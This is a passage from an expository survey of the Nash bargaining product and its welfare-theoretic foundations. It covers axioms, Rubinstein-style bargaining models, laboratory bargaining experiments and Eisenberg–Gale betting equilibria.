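Kaneko and Nakamura let one state serve as the reference point for everybody. They assumed an origin that is among the worst states anyone can imagine for every member of society, and they measured each person's gain from there. This fixes the zero of each scale and leaves only the units free. Their outcomes include lotteries, and a person's utility from a lottery is its expected utility. They imposed four conditions:

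1. Pareto: if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society prefers it too.
2. Independence with neutrality: the ranking of two outcomes depends only on how people rate those two and the origin, and not on what the outcomes are called.
3. Anonymity: swapping people's preferences leaves the social ranking unchanged.
4. Continuity: small changes in utilities do not cause jumps in the ranking.

The only ranking that meets these conditions orders outcomes by the product of people's gains over the origin. The proof uses a lemma from Osborne's paper to derive a product with exponents, and anonymity then makes the exponents equal.

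A two-person example shows where the exponents come from. Suppose society is indifferent between gains of (1, 1) and (4, 1/2). Changing the units of either person's gains does not affect society's ranking, so we can multiply the first person's gains by 4 and the second's by 1/2. Society must then also be indifferent between (4, 1/2) and (16, 1/4). The intermediate point (2, 0.71) ties with these too. If (1, 1) were better than (2, 0.71), then multiplying the gains by 2 and 0.71 would show that (2, 0.71) is better than (4, 1/2). So (1, 1) would be better than (4, 1/2), which contradicts the tie.

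Repeating these steps fills in a curve of tied points, with u₁ × u₂² equal to 1 at every point. Rescaling that curve gives the other curves of ties, so society ranks outcomes by u₁ × u₂². A different initial tie would give different exponents. Continuity guarantees that some such tie exists unless one person's gains count for nothing.

Anonymity rules out the tie between (1, 1) and (4, 1/2) under u₁ × u₂². If those points tie, (1, 1) must also tie with (1/2, 4), but u₁ × u₂² is 1 at (1, 1) and 8 at (1/2, 4). The only ties with (1, 1) that still hold when the two utilities are swapped are with points where the plain product u₁ × u₂ is 1, such as (4, 1/4).

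d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, derive the weighted product from a theorem about sums. If each person's zero is arbitrary but the units are not, then continuity and a Pareto condition lead to a weighted sum of utilities. Taking logarithms turns a change of unit into a change of zero, because log(cu) is log c + log u. The same theorem therefore gives a weighted sum of logarithms when the units are arbitrary and the zeros are not.

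### Which comparisons lead to which rule

Kevin Roberts extended this approach in *Interpersonal Comparability and Social Choice Theory* (1980), which works out the welfare functions that each kind of utility comparison allows. The table combines his results with related ones from the same period. Its entries hold if society treats people alike, respects unanimous preferences, never favors the better off, and gives people no influence over choices that do not affect them (separability).

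| Comparisons that carry meaning | What is arbitrary in the scales | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| differences between one person's utilities and another's | each person's zero, and one common unit | sum of utilities |
| who is better off than whom | everything except the order of all utility levels | max-min |
| both of the above | one common zero and one common unit | sum of utilities or max-min |
| ratios between one person's utilities and another's | one common unit | the alpha-fair family |
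| ratios within each person's utilities | each person's unit | product |

The third row is surprisingly restrictive. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, describes a society indifferent between utilities of (10, 10) and (8, 14). If the common zero and unit are both arbitrary, a change of scale can halve or double the two deviations from 10, so the society must also be indifferent between (10, 10) and either (9, 12) or (6, 18). Such a society cannot become more concerned about inequality as inequality grows.

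The product fails this test. It ranks (5, 20) equal to (10, 10), but halving the deviations from (10, 10) gives (7.5, 15), which it ranks above both. The product and the rest of the alpha-fair family, except its two ends, therefore depend on a meaningful zero.

With such a zero and a common unit, any member of the alpha-fair family can be used, and the measurement of utility gives no reason to prefer one alpha over another. Without the common unit, only alpha equal to one remains. Roberts doubts that people understand ratios between persons as easily as differences. Most of us can make sense of the claim that Ann is better off than Ben, but it is less clear what it means for Ann to be three times as well off. This counts in favor of the product, which requires only ratios within one person's utility, such as Ann being three times as far above her own zero in one outcome as in another.

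### The choice of origin

Fixing a zero for each person's utility already involves a comparison between people. D'Aspremont and Gevers point out that ratios within one person's utilities retain some interpersonal information, because each person's utility is set to zero at his or her worst alternative, even if that alternative differs between people. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) discusses the older claim that social choice needs comparisons of welfare between people, and concludes that the claim is false when read narrowly but that a broader version fits the current theory well.

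Kaneko and Nakamura's worst state has a practical advantage over the bargainers' disagreement point. As d'Aspremont and Gevers note, a product of gains over the status quo does not rank outcomes that leave anyone no better off than before. Most tax reforms would do so. When gains are measured from a very bad state instead, nearly every realistic outcome gives everyone a positive gain.

But which trade has the largest product can depend heavily on the bad state we choose. Among the trades that neither Bill nor Jack would refuse, if the bad state is 100 units below each man's starting position, the product is largest at (14, 4), where it is 114 × 104 = 11,856, compared with 112 × 105 = 11,760 at Nash's trade. If the bad state is 1,000 units below Bill's starting position and 100 below Jack's, the largest product among these trades is at (0, 8.5).

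This happens because a distant origin makes the product behave like a weighted sum. If a person starts D units above the origin and gains a much smaller amount g, the logarithm of D + g is approximately log D + g/D. Maximizing the product means maximizing the sum of these logarithms, which is almost the same as maximizing the sum of the gains, each divided by that person's D. If Bill's distance is 1,000 and Jack's is 100, a unit for Jack counts about ten times as much as a unit for Bill.

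Changing Bill's unit would change his D and his gains by the same factor, so the rule is still scale invariant. However, whoever selects the worst state effectively selects the weights. If that state is terrible for Bill but only unpleasant for Jack, Bill's ordinary gains count for less. Kaneko and Nakamura's four conditions do not determine how terrible the state should be.

The product has further problems when utilities are zero or negative. In *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, Weymark and Tsui (1997) examined every continuous ranking that stays the same when each person's utility is rescaled separately. When all utilities are positive, the only such rankings are weighted products. If some utilities may be zero, no such ranking can count every gain for one person as an improvement when nobody else loses.

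The equal-weight product ranks (e, 2) level with (2e, 1) for any positive e. As e shrinks, these points approach (0, 2) and (0, 1), so a continuous ranking must treat those two as level as well, although the second person has twice as much at (0, 2). This violates the condition that society approve any change that benefits someone and harms no one. We can keep the product by requiring only that society approve changes that benefit everyone. If utilities may also be negative, even this weaker condition leads to a dictatorship, in which the social ranking follows one person's utility.

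### Dividing by each person's range

Scale invariance allows rules other than the product if a rule may use more information about the options. One such rule, relative utilitarianism, rescales each person's utilities so that their worst option is 0 and their best is 1, then adds them up. Changing a person's unit has no effect because it changes their range in the same proportion. Arrow credited the normalization to a suggestion by Kaplan. In *Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Bargaining Solutions*, Miyagawa (2002) credits the bargaining version, which sets disagreement to 0, to Cao in 1982.

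Miyagawa considers all rules that maximize some suitable function of these normalized utilities. Maximizing the product gives Nash's solution, maximizing the lowest normalized utility gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and maximizing the sum gives relative utilitarianism. Maximizing any other alpha-fair function would also give a scale-invariant rule.

Relative utilitarianism divides each person's gain by their maximum, 18 for Bill and 8.5 for Jack, and adds the results. The total is 1.255 for Nash's trade and 1.248 for the trade worth (14, 4), so Nash's trade is narrowly chosen. With gains normalized this way, any alpha from 0 to about 2.8 selects that trade, compared with about 0.79 to 1.25 without normalization.

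The disadvantage is that options nobody chooses can affect the result. Arrow complained that adding an option everyone considers the worst could change the top of the ranking. Suppose two people can choose among options with utilities of (10, 8), (6, 10) and (2, 8), and we then add two more options, one at a time.

| Options | Normalized total for (10, 8) | Normalized total for (6, 10) |
|---|---|---|
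| the original three | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| with (0, 0) added | 1.80 | 1.60 |
| with (30, 0) added as well | 1.13 | 1.20 |

Adding (0, 0) widens the second person's range and moves the choice from (6, 10) to (10, 8). D'Aspremont and Gevers reply that this criticism is much weaker if the list always includes the worst imaginable outcome. But then adding (30, 0) moves the choice back to (6, 10), even though the rescaled total of (30, 0) is only 1. The new option widens the first person's range, so that person's other gains count for less.

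The product of gains over (0, 0) is 80 for the first option and 60 for the second, whatever other options are on the list. Kaneko and Nakamura's independence condition lets the ranking depend on the worst state but not on each person's best one. Scale invariance implies alpha equal to one only when combined with that exclusion of best states. This asymmetry is defensible because new opportunities appear often, and a worst imaginable state need not change when they do. But the case against Nash's own independence axiom also applies here.

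### Lotteries and Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, Harsanyi had proved that society must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of individual utilities, rather than a product, if two assumptions hold. Every individual and society as a whole must follow von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for choice under risk, and society must be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is.

The crucial axiom is independence for lotteries, which differs from the conditions on irrelevant alternatives. If society likes one outcome at least as much as another, it must still do so when each is mixed with the same chance of a third outcome. So if society is indifferent between two outcomes, it is also indifferent between either of them and a coin toss between them.

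The product violates this axiom, because a coin toss between two tied outcomes, such as (4, 1) and (1, 4), can have a larger product than either outcome. Kaneko and Nakamura accepted the violation. The best-known reason for accepting it comes from an example that Peter Diamond published in 1967. D'Aspremont and Gevers present a later version, in which society has three ways to give an extra unit of utility to identical twins. The table adds the product scores.

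| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected sum | Product of expected utilities | Expected product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| give it to the first twin | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| toss a coin for it | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| toss a coin, and give a unit to both or neither | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

A utilitarian is indifferent among all three policies. Many people prefer the second, tossing a coin for a single unit, to favoring the first twin, because it gives both a chance. Kaneko and Nakamura's rule also ranks the second policy above the first, since it multiplies expected utilities. But many people also prefer the third policy to the second, because the twins end up equal, and the rule ranks those two the same. Taking the product after the coin has landed, and then averaging over heads and tails, ranks the third policy highest but gives the first two the same score. Ben-Porath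 and colleagues suggested averaging a score from before the toss with one from after it. With these products, the averages for the three policies are 0, 0.125 and 0.375, which fits both preferences.

Harsanyi answered that people should judge social policies as they judge risks in their own lives. Someone with an equal chance of being either twin has an expected utility of 1/2 under every policy, so they have no reason to prefer one. Preferring the toss also causes a problem when decisions are made in sequence. If the coin lands heads, the first twin should receive the unit, but a second toss would again offer each twin an expected utility of 1/2. The product is higher with another toss than with handing over the unit, and this is true after every toss, so neither twin ever receives the unit. D'Aspremont and Gevers mention the ease of making decisions in sequence as a major advantage of expected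 utility.

A defender of the toss can reasonably reply that the second twin has already had a fair chance. But this makes the value of an outcome depend on how it came about, and a product of current expected utilities does not include that history. The rule would therefore have to apply once, at the start, and bind everyone to the result.

Utilitarianism also has a difficulty, because Harsanyi's theorem does not provide the weights. Even if society gives everyone a weight of one, it still has to choose each person's unit of utility. Two people with identical preferences over lotteries can have utilities on different scales, and the sum then favors the one with the larger numbers. Relative utilitarianism removes the arbitrary choice of units and keeps Harsanyi's axiom for lotteries, but it lets unchosen options affect the ranking.

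No rule that counts everyone's gains can avoid all of these drawbacks. If society follows the lottery axiom and ranks outcomes only by the utilities they provide, d'Aspremont and Gevers's version of Harsanyi's theorem implies that it ranks them by a sum of utilities with fixed positive weights. Changing the unit of one person's utility can then reverse the ranking.

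## Bargaining procedures and laboratory tests, 1974 to the present

Neither Nash's axioms nor the theorems about social rankings explain how two people who each want as much as possible would reach the agreement with the largest product of gains. Nash also wanted his solution to follow from the parties' own moves, a project economists call the Nash program. Without any assumption about fairness, a theorist lists the moves open to each party, looks for equilibria (in which neither party can do better by changing only its own strategy), and checks which agreement results.

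### Products from self-interest

In Nash's 1953 model, Ann and Ben each demand a certain utility without knowing the other's demand. If the demands are jointly feasible, both get what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. If they are dividing 10 units and Ann expects Ben to demand 7, her best reply is to demand 3, so every efficient division is an equilibrium, and the model does not determine which one they reach.

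*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes how Nash narrowed down the equilibria by making the limits on feasible demands slightly uncertain. Let P be the probability that Ann's demand u₁ and Ben's demand u₂ turn out to be feasible together. Ann chooses u₁ to maximize u₁ × P, and Ben chooses u₂ to maximize u₂ × P. The pair of demands that maximizes u₁ × u₂ × P does both, because each player treats the other's demand as fixed. When there is little uncertainty, P is close to one for almost every feasible pair, so this equilibrium is close to the feasible pair with the largest product u₁ × u₂. Nash proved that every other equilibrium with a chance of agreement is also close to that pair. Anbarci and Sun quote Luce and Raiffa, who called this use of uncertainty "a completely artificial mathematical escape" from the problem of multiple equilibria.

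In 1992, Rubinstein, Safra and Thomson published a procedure without the uncertainty. Ann proposes a division. Ben replies with his own division and chooses a probability p that the talks continue. If the talks end, both get nothing. If they continue, Ann chooses between Ben's division and a lottery that gives her original proposal with probability p.

Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing one unit and Ann asks for 0.8. Her lottery is worth 0.8p, so if Ben offers her x, the highest p at which she still takes his offer is x/0.8. His expected payoff is p(1 − x), which equals x(1 − x)/0.8. Ben therefore maximizes his own payoff by maximizing the product of the two shares. He offers her one half and sets p at 0.625, so each expects only about 0.31. Ann would have done better to ask for one half. Anbarci and Sun replace the lottery's probability with a power of p, and each power leads to a different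 weighted Nash product.

### Alternating offers

Rubinstein's 1982 model is closer to ordinary haggling. Ann proposes a division of one unit of money. Ben either accepts it or makes a counteroffer one period later. Ann then has the same choice, and they continue alternating, with no deadline, until one accepts. Only delay reduces the value of a share. A share x after t periods is worth x × δ₁^t to Ann and x × δ₂^t to Ben, where the discount factors δ₁ and δ₂ are between 0 and 1.

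Ben can ignore a threat by Ann to reject anything below 0.9, because she would regret carrying it out. Rubinstein therefore looked for subgame-perfect equilibria, in which each party's plan is best at every point in the negotiation, including points the parties never reach.

Suppose that Ann asks for x whenever she proposes, and that Ben asks for y whenever he does. Neither should offer more than the other needs in order to accept. If Ann rejects Ben's offer, she gets x one period later, which is worth δ₁x now, so Ben offers her exactly that:

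1 − y = δ₁x.

By the same reasoning, Ann offers Ben

1 − x = δ₂y.

Substituting y = 1 − δ₁x into the second equation gives 1 − x = δ₂(1 − δ₁x), and therefore

x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

Ben accepts this at once. With both discount factors at 0.9, Ann gets 0.526.

This shows that x is an equilibrium share but not that it is the only one. Shaked and Sutton found a short proof that it is the only one. Let m be the least that Ann gets in any equilibrium when she proposes first, and let M be the most that Ben gets in any equilibrium when he proposes first. Ben can expect at most δ₂M from rejecting Ann's offer, so m is at least 1 − δ₂M. Ann can secure δ₁m by rejecting Ben's offer, so M is at most 1 − δ₁m. Combining the two gives m ≥ 1 − δ₂(1 − δ₁m), so m is at least x. Since x is an equilibrium share, m equals x. The same argument with "least" and "most" exchanged shows that Ann cannot get more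 than x.

### The limit of rapid offers

Ann's share depends partly on her moving first, an advantage that shrinks as offers come faster. Suppose that Ann's discount rate is r₁ per period and Ben's is r₂. If the time between offers is t periods, the discount factors are e^(−r₁t) and e^(−r₂t). For small t, 1 − e^(−rt) is approximately rt, so Ann's share approaches

r₂/(r₁ + r₂).

The table uses discount rates of 5% for Ann and 10% for Ben.

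| Periods between offers | Ann's share if she proposes first | Ann's share if Ben proposes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.683 | 0.650 |
| 0.1 | 0.668 | 0.665 |
| approaching 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Ann gets twice as much as Ben because her discount rate is half of his. The same weights apply when the frontier is curved. If Ann proposes utilities (u₁, u₂) and Ben proposes (v₁, v₂), then v₁ = δ₁u₁ and u₂ = δ₂v₂, because each offer leaves the other party indifferent between accepting and waiting. The weighted product is Ann's utility raised to the power 1/r₁ times Ben's raised to the power 1/r₂. Moving from Ann's proposal to Ben's multiplies the first factor by e^(−t) and the second by e^t, so both proposals have the same weighted product. The point on the frontier with the largest weighted product lies between them, and both proposals approach that point as t shrinks. Scaled to sum to one, the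 weights are r₂/(r₁ + r₂) for Ann and r₁/(r₁ + r₂) for Ben.

To derive the Nash product, Harsanyi needed Zeuthen's conjecture about which party concedes. In Rubinstein's model nobody has to concede, because both parties can work out in advance what each would accept. But the result depends on how delay hurts them. If each period of delay costs each party a fixed sum instead of a percentage, and Ann proposes first, she gets the whole unit when her cost is slightly lower than Ben's, but only an amount equal to Ben's cost when hers is slightly higher. The smallest coin can matter too. If the parties must divide a dollar into whole cents and have the same discount factor, above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium.

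### Impatience and the risk of breakdown

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares two reasons for reaching an agreement: impatience, as in Rubinstein's model, and the risk that the negotiation will break down.

In the breakdown version, delay itself costs nothing, but each rejection carries a probability p that some outside event ends the talks for good. Ann is then left with b₁ and Ben with b₂. The conditions for acceptance become

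v₁ − b₁ = (1 − p)(u₁ − b₁) and u₂ − b₂ = (1 − p)(v₂ − b₂).

The same event ends the talks for both parties, so the same factor, 1 − p, appears in both equations. The product of the parties' gains over their breakdown payoffs is therefore the same for both proposals, without exponents. As p approaches zero, the agreement approaches Nash's original solution with equal weights.

The utilities in the version with a risk of breakdown represent choices among gambles, as in Nash's paper, while those in the version with impatience represent choices between smaller payments now and larger ones later. Choices of the second kind do not determine the weights uniquely. For example, Ann's utility x × e^(−0.05t) ranks dated payments in the same order as its square, x² × e^(−0.10t). If we use the square, she and Ben have the same discount rate and equal weights, but her utility from a share x becomes x².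 The product x²(1 − x) is largest at 2/3, so the predicted division is the same. We could not square her utility in the version with a risk of breakdown, because that would change which gambles she prefers.

The disagreement point also differs, since it is the payoff from haggling forever (zero here) when the pressure to agree comes from impatience, and the payoffs after the talks collapse when it comes from a risk of breakdown. Binmore and colleagues' 1989 survey gives a formula for cases with both impatience and a risk of breakdown. If breakdown occurs at a rate of k per period, party i's weight is proportional to 1/(k + rᵢ) and its disagreement payoff is k × bᵢ/(k + rᵢ), where rᵢ is its discount rate and bᵢ is its breakdown payoff. Suppose Ann and Ben divide 100, with the same discount rates as before and breakdown payoffs of 20 for Ann and 0 for Ben.

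| Breakdown rate per period | Ann's weight | Ann's disagreement payoff | Ann's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0 | 66.7 |
| 5% | 0.600 | 10 | 64.0 |
| 20% | 0.545 | 16 | 61.8 |
| far above both discount rates | 0.500 | 20 | 60.0 |

An economist who uses this model therefore cannot choose the weights and the disagreement point separately. Using weights based on patience with the payoffs that follow a collapse in bargaining would give Ann 73.3, more than in any row of the table. When workers strike, for example, the relevant disagreement payoffs are what they and the firm receive during the stoppage.

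A party may also leave voluntarily and take an offer elsewhere. In the survey's model, such an outside option affects the outcome only if it is better than what the party would get by bargaining. If Ann and Ben are equally patient and Ann could get 20 elsewhere, they still split 100 equally, because her threat to leave for 20 isn't credible. If she could get 60 elsewhere, she gets exactly 60. Models of wage negotiation commonly treat the outside option as the disagreement point, which would give her 60 in the first case and 80 in the second.

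This result assumes that Ann can leave only after rejecting an offer from Ben. Shaked showed that if she can leave right after Ben rejects hers, the game has multiple equilibria. In some of them, Ben believes her when she says that an offer is final.

### Three or more parties

With three parties, alternating offers no longer determine the division. In an example by Shaked, three people take turns proposing how to divide one unit, and both of the others must accept. If their common discount factor is at least one half, every division is an equilibrium. Suppose everyone expects a certain division, but the proposer asks for a larger share. At least one of the others is then offered less than half. That person rejects the proposal because everyone would then expect them to receive the whole unit in the next period, which is worth at least half a unit today.

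Theorists can exclude such equilibria by requiring stationary strategies, which do not depend on what happened earlier. The shares are then in the ratio 1 : δ : δ², or 37%, 33% and 30% when the discount factor δ is 0.9, and they become equal as δ approaches one. Binmore and colleagues doubt that this requirement is justified, because it also prevents people from learning from what others have done. For example, if Ann's equilibrium offer is an equal split but she has always demanded 60%, Ben must still expect her to offer an equal split next time.

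Anbarci and Sun report a 2010 proof by Kultti and Vartiainen that, with three or more parties, rapid offers reliably lead to the outcome that maximizes the weighted product only if the frontier is smooth. Barter over whole objects, like Bill and Jack's, produces a frontier with corners.

Weights can also come from drawing the proposer at random in each round. As the risk of breakdown after a rejection approaches zero, the stationary equilibrium approaches the weighted Nash solution, and each party's weight is its probability of being the proposer. Anbarci and Sun cite three papers with this result, by Laruelle and Valenciano, by Britz, Herings and Predtetchinski, and by Miyakawa.

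For example, suppose three parties divide one unit of money, their chances of proposing are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a rejection ends the talks with a probability of 10%. Suppose also that they expect shares equal to these chances. The first party can then offer the others 0.27 and 0.18, which are 90% of what they expect, and keep 0.55. When someone else proposes, it gets 0.45. Since it proposes half the time, it expects 0.5, as assumed. The same calculation gives the others 0.3 and 0.2, so the expectations are consistent. Vidal-Puga's procedure for groups gives larger groups more power in the same way, by giving them more chances to propose.

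Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2024), in *Bargaining via Weber's law*, derive weights from perception. Weber's law holds that people notice a change only if it exceeds a certain fraction of the starting amount. In their model, a party keeps asking for more as long as it would notice the increase and the other party's loss would be too small to matter. Suppose Ann's threshold is 1% and Ben's is 2%. She stops where a 1% gain for her would mean a 2% loss for him, which is the weighted Nash solution with twice as much weight for Ann. This derivation does not assume independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it requires small thresholds. If they are large and the parties' utilities curve differently, the outcome generally differs from Nash's.

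### Dollars and poker chips

These models all describe highly rational bargainers who care only about their own payoffs. In *Two-person bargaining* (1974), Nydegger and Owen tested Nash's axioms on 30 pairs of students, who sat face to face and knew what every agreement was worth to both of them. Roth and Malouf's *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (1982) reports the results for each group of ten pairs.

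The first ten pairs all split a dollar equally. The next ten also divided a dollar, but one person in each pair could receive at most 60 cents. All ten pairs still chose 50 cents each, as independence of irrelevant alternatives requires. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would have given 37.5 cents to the person with the limit and 62.5 cents to the other.

The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, worth 1 cent each to one person and 2 cents each to the other. Because of scale invariance, Nash's solution is still 30 chips each. All ten pairs instead gave 40 chips to the first person and 20 to the second, so that each received 40 cents.

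All 30 agreements fit a single rule, equal money for both players. The second group's choice is therefore weak evidence for the independence principle, because the 60-cent cap still allowed an equal split. Nydegger and Owen also treated money as utility, although Nash's theory allows two people to value the same sum differently.

### Lottery tickets

Roth and Malouf had removed this assumption in a 1979 experiment by having people bargain over lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning a personal prize, and anyone who did not win got nothing. If we set the utility of the prize to 1 and of nothing to 0, a person with 40 tickets has a utility of 0.4, regardless of the prize or the person's attitude to risk. The feasible utilities therefore do not depend on the prizes, and Nash's solution is always 50 tickets each.

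The participants negotiated anonymously through computer terminals. Eleven pairs knew both prizes, while in the other eight each person knew only their own. Each participant played four games against different opponents. In two of the games, one person could receive at most 60 tickets. The table shows how many more tickets, on average, the person with the smaller prize received than their opponent. Where the prizes were equal, it shows how many more the person without the 60-ticket limit received.

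| Prizes | Cap of 60 tickets for one person | Both prizes known | Only own prize known |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | no | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $1 and $1 | yes | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | no | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | yes | 21.6 | 2.5 |

Equal expected winnings would require 75 tickets for the person with the $1.25 prize and 25 for the other. When there was no cap, people who knew both prizes moved about two thirds of the way from an equal division to that split. They divided the tickets roughly 67 to 33, which gave them expected winnings of $0.84 and $1.23. Those who knew only their own prize stayed close to an equal division.

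That result seems to support scale invariance when people cannot compare their payoffs, but Roth and Malouf noted that people may instead be dividing equally whatever they can both see. In their 1982 experiment, people systematically violated scale invariance even when each had only partial information.

*Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) reviews two further experiments. In the first, from 1981, the prizes were chips that the experimenters would exchange for money. Some participants knew how many chips the other person could win but not what the chips were worth. They still divided the tickets about equally, so a difference in chips did not have the effect that a difference in money had.

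Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, then varied what each bargainer knew, with prizes of $20 and $5. The outcome depended mainly on whether the bargainer with the $5 prize knew both prizes. Disagreement was also more common when bargainers were unsure what their opponents knew.

Roth and Schoumaker attribute these results to people's expectations. Suppose a man has bargained many times against opponents who secretly work for the experimenter and always let him have 80% of the money. A new opponent who knows this history would take a risk by demanding more than 20%. In Roth and Schoumaker's experiment, different expectations could be self-sustaining in the same game and led to different payoffs. Rubinstein's model cannot produce this pattern because it has only one equilibrium, whereas Nash's original demand game has an equilibrium at every efficient division.

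### Chicken farms in Paris and Tokyo

In *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, Navarro and Veszteg (2020) tested the axioms separately with 102 participants in Paris and 108 in Tokyo. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, and could chat and exchange offers freely. The hens laid eggs, which the experimenters bought for one euro cent or one yen each. The number of eggs per hen, the taxes and each person's fallback varied across 12 situations, and both people could see all these numbers.

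The table compares three rules in four of the situations. All amounts are for farmers A and B, in euro cents or yen. The deal-me-out rule divides the money equally unless someone would then get less than their fallback, in which case that person gets exactly the fallback. The last column gives the percentage of agreements in which both people got at least their fallback.

| Eggs per hen | Fallbacks | Nash solution | Equal money | Deal-me-out | Neither below fallback |
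|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 30 and 30 | 75 and 75 | 75 and 75 | 75 and 75 | 96% |
| 1 and 2 | 30 and 60 | 75 and 150 | 100 and 100 | 100 and 100 | 100% |
| 1 and 1 | 90 and 30 | 105 and 45 | 75 and 75 | 90 and 60 | 79% |
| 2 and 1 | 180 and 30 | 210 and 45 | 100 and 100 | 180 and 60 | 48% |

The results largely supported efficiency, as about 86% of the pairs reached an agreement and 99% of the agreements used all 150 hens. They also supported symmetry, as 90% of the pairs divided the hens equally in the first situation. But they contradicted scale invariance. In the second situation, where B's hens laid twice as many eggs, the most common agreement gave A 100 hens and B 50, so that both earned 100. Over all the situations, an extra egg per hen reduced a person's share by about 16 hens.

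The evidence for independence comes from a 66% tax on one person's earnings above a threshold. The tax had little or no effect when the agreements that pairs usually made without it were below the threshold. In two situations, the tax made it impossible for both people to earn 100, and the taxed person earned about 11 less on average, as Kalai and Smorodinsky's monotonicity condition requires. However, a direct comparison in Paris for one of these situations found no significant change. Rules that equalize money also satisfy both conditions, so this evidence does not favor the Nash product.

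In the fourth situation, over half of the agreements gave someone less than their fallback, which they could have received by quitting. This is the most surprising failure, because Nash and his critics took for granted that nobody would accept less than their fallback. People did so for equality, but less often as the sacrifice grew. When an equal split gave the favored person 17% less than their fallback, 32% of agreements were equal. At 44% less, the figure was 19%, and at 62% less, nobody chose an equal split. Disagreement was also more common when an equal split left someone below their fallback. In 64% of the pairs that failed to agree, the person with the lower fallback had refused to earn less than the other.

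The next table shows how well different rules fit all the agreements. A smaller distance means a closer fit.

| Rule | Average distance from the agreements | Agreements that match the rule |
|---|---|---|
| deal-me-out | 11.7 | 43.0% |
| equal gains over the fallbacks | 15.2 | 24.4% |
| Nash solution | 17.3 | 27.7% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 17.3 | 12.7% |
| equal money | 20.6 | 45.5% |
| money in proportion to the fallbacks | 23.0 | 19.3% |

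Navarro and Veszteg used the fallbacks as Nash's disagreement point. But their participants could quit at any time, so the fallbacks also resemble outside options. If we treat them as outside options, Rubinstein's model with equally patient parties predicts the deal-me-out result in the third and fourth situations. Some of the Nash solution's poor fit may therefore come from using the fallbacks as the disagreement point. This does not explain the failure of scale invariance, because the model still predicts 75 and 150 in the second situation.

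Shares in the experiment also responded less to fallbacks than Nash's solution with equal weights predicts. One more hen in a person's fallback should add 0.5 hens to that person's share under that solution, but it added less than 0.1 in most situations and about 0.3 where equality conflicted with a fallback.

Navarro and Veszteg also looked for differences in bargaining skill by estimating a fixed advantage for each person across all rounds. Advantages of more than 10 hens out of 150 were extremely rare, and they conclude that their data do not support the widespread use of unequal weights. This result counts against using weights to represent personal skill, but it does not test weights based on headcount or on unequal chances to propose, since every participant represented one person and could make offers at any time.

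To check whether the farming story had influenced people, they repeated the experiment with 84 new participants, who divided tokens instead of hens. Scale invariance failed again, and deal-me-out again fit the results most closely.

### Tests of behavior and rules as norms

The Nash product is not fair merely because a bargaining procedure leads to it. Binmore and colleagues state that their theory has only peripheral relevance to what a just agreement would be. In Rubinstein's model, the more patient party gets more. A worker without savings may be impatient because the rent is due, and few people would consider that a reason to pay the worker less. Weights based on patience are useful for predicting a wage, but an arbitrator has good reason to ignore them.

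The failure of scale invariance in the experiments does not refute the principle that a pure change of unit should not matter, because B really can earn more when B's hens lay twice as many eggs. In the lottery games, agreements differed with what people knew about the prizes, even though the feasible utilities and the disagreement point stayed the same. This result contradicts welfarism, the assumption that only the feasible utilities and the disagreement point matter to a bargain, which underlies both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions.

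It is less clear whether participants equalized money because they thought it was fair. If people with a $20 prize had thought so, those who knew both prizes should have given up tickets even when their opponents did not know both prizes. The outcome depended mainly on what the person with the $5 prize knew, so equality seems to have been largely a bargaining argument for the person who benefited from it. The chicken farmers are better evidence of a sincere preference, because some of them gave up money they could have kept by quitting.

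People may bargain unfairly, so their behavior cannot by itself refute a norm, but it can refute factual claims used to support the norm, such as the claim that reasonable people would agree to it. An employer who used the Nash product to divide a bonus among colleagues who knew each other's pay should expect complaints if the result was unequal in money. The experiments are less informative about a hospital or a charity, where equal money may bring very unequal benefits, because nearly all the participants were students playing for small sums, for whom equal money probably meant roughly equal benefit. The participants were also bargaining for themselves, and the judgments of impartial people would be better evidence of what people consider fair.

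## Market prices, network rates and the name proportional fairness, 1959 to 2012

Prices can lead people to the outcome with the largest Nash product even if they never negotiate and care only about themselves. Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale showed this in 1959 for bets on a horse race. In 1997, Frank Kelly reached the same formula while working out how to charge for the use of data networks, and he named the result proportional fairness.

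### Bets, budgets and prices

In pari-mutuel betting, all bets go into one pool, and those who backed the winning horse divide it in proportion to their bets. *Racetrack Betting and Consensus of Subjective Probabilities* (Brown and Lin, 2012) restates Eisenberg and Gale's model of this kind of betting. Each bettor has a budget and an opinion about every horse's chances, and bets only on the horses with the highest expected return at the final odds. Eisenberg and Gale proved that an equilibrium exists and that each horse's share of the pool is unique.

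Suppose Ann and Ben each bet 50 on a race between two horses. Ann gives the first horse an 80% chance of winning, and Ben gives it 40%. In equilibrium, Ann bets everything on the first horse and Ben bets everything on the second. Each unit bet on the winner returns 2, so Ann expects 1.60 per unit and Ben expects 1.20. Neither would do better by switching. Half the pool is on the first horse, although Ann and Ben's average estimate of its chances is 60%. Brown and Lin suggest that such gaps may partly explain why favorites attract too little money at real racetracks. They also show that if bettors arrive one at a time and each backs the best horse at the current odds, the odds converge to the equilibrium.

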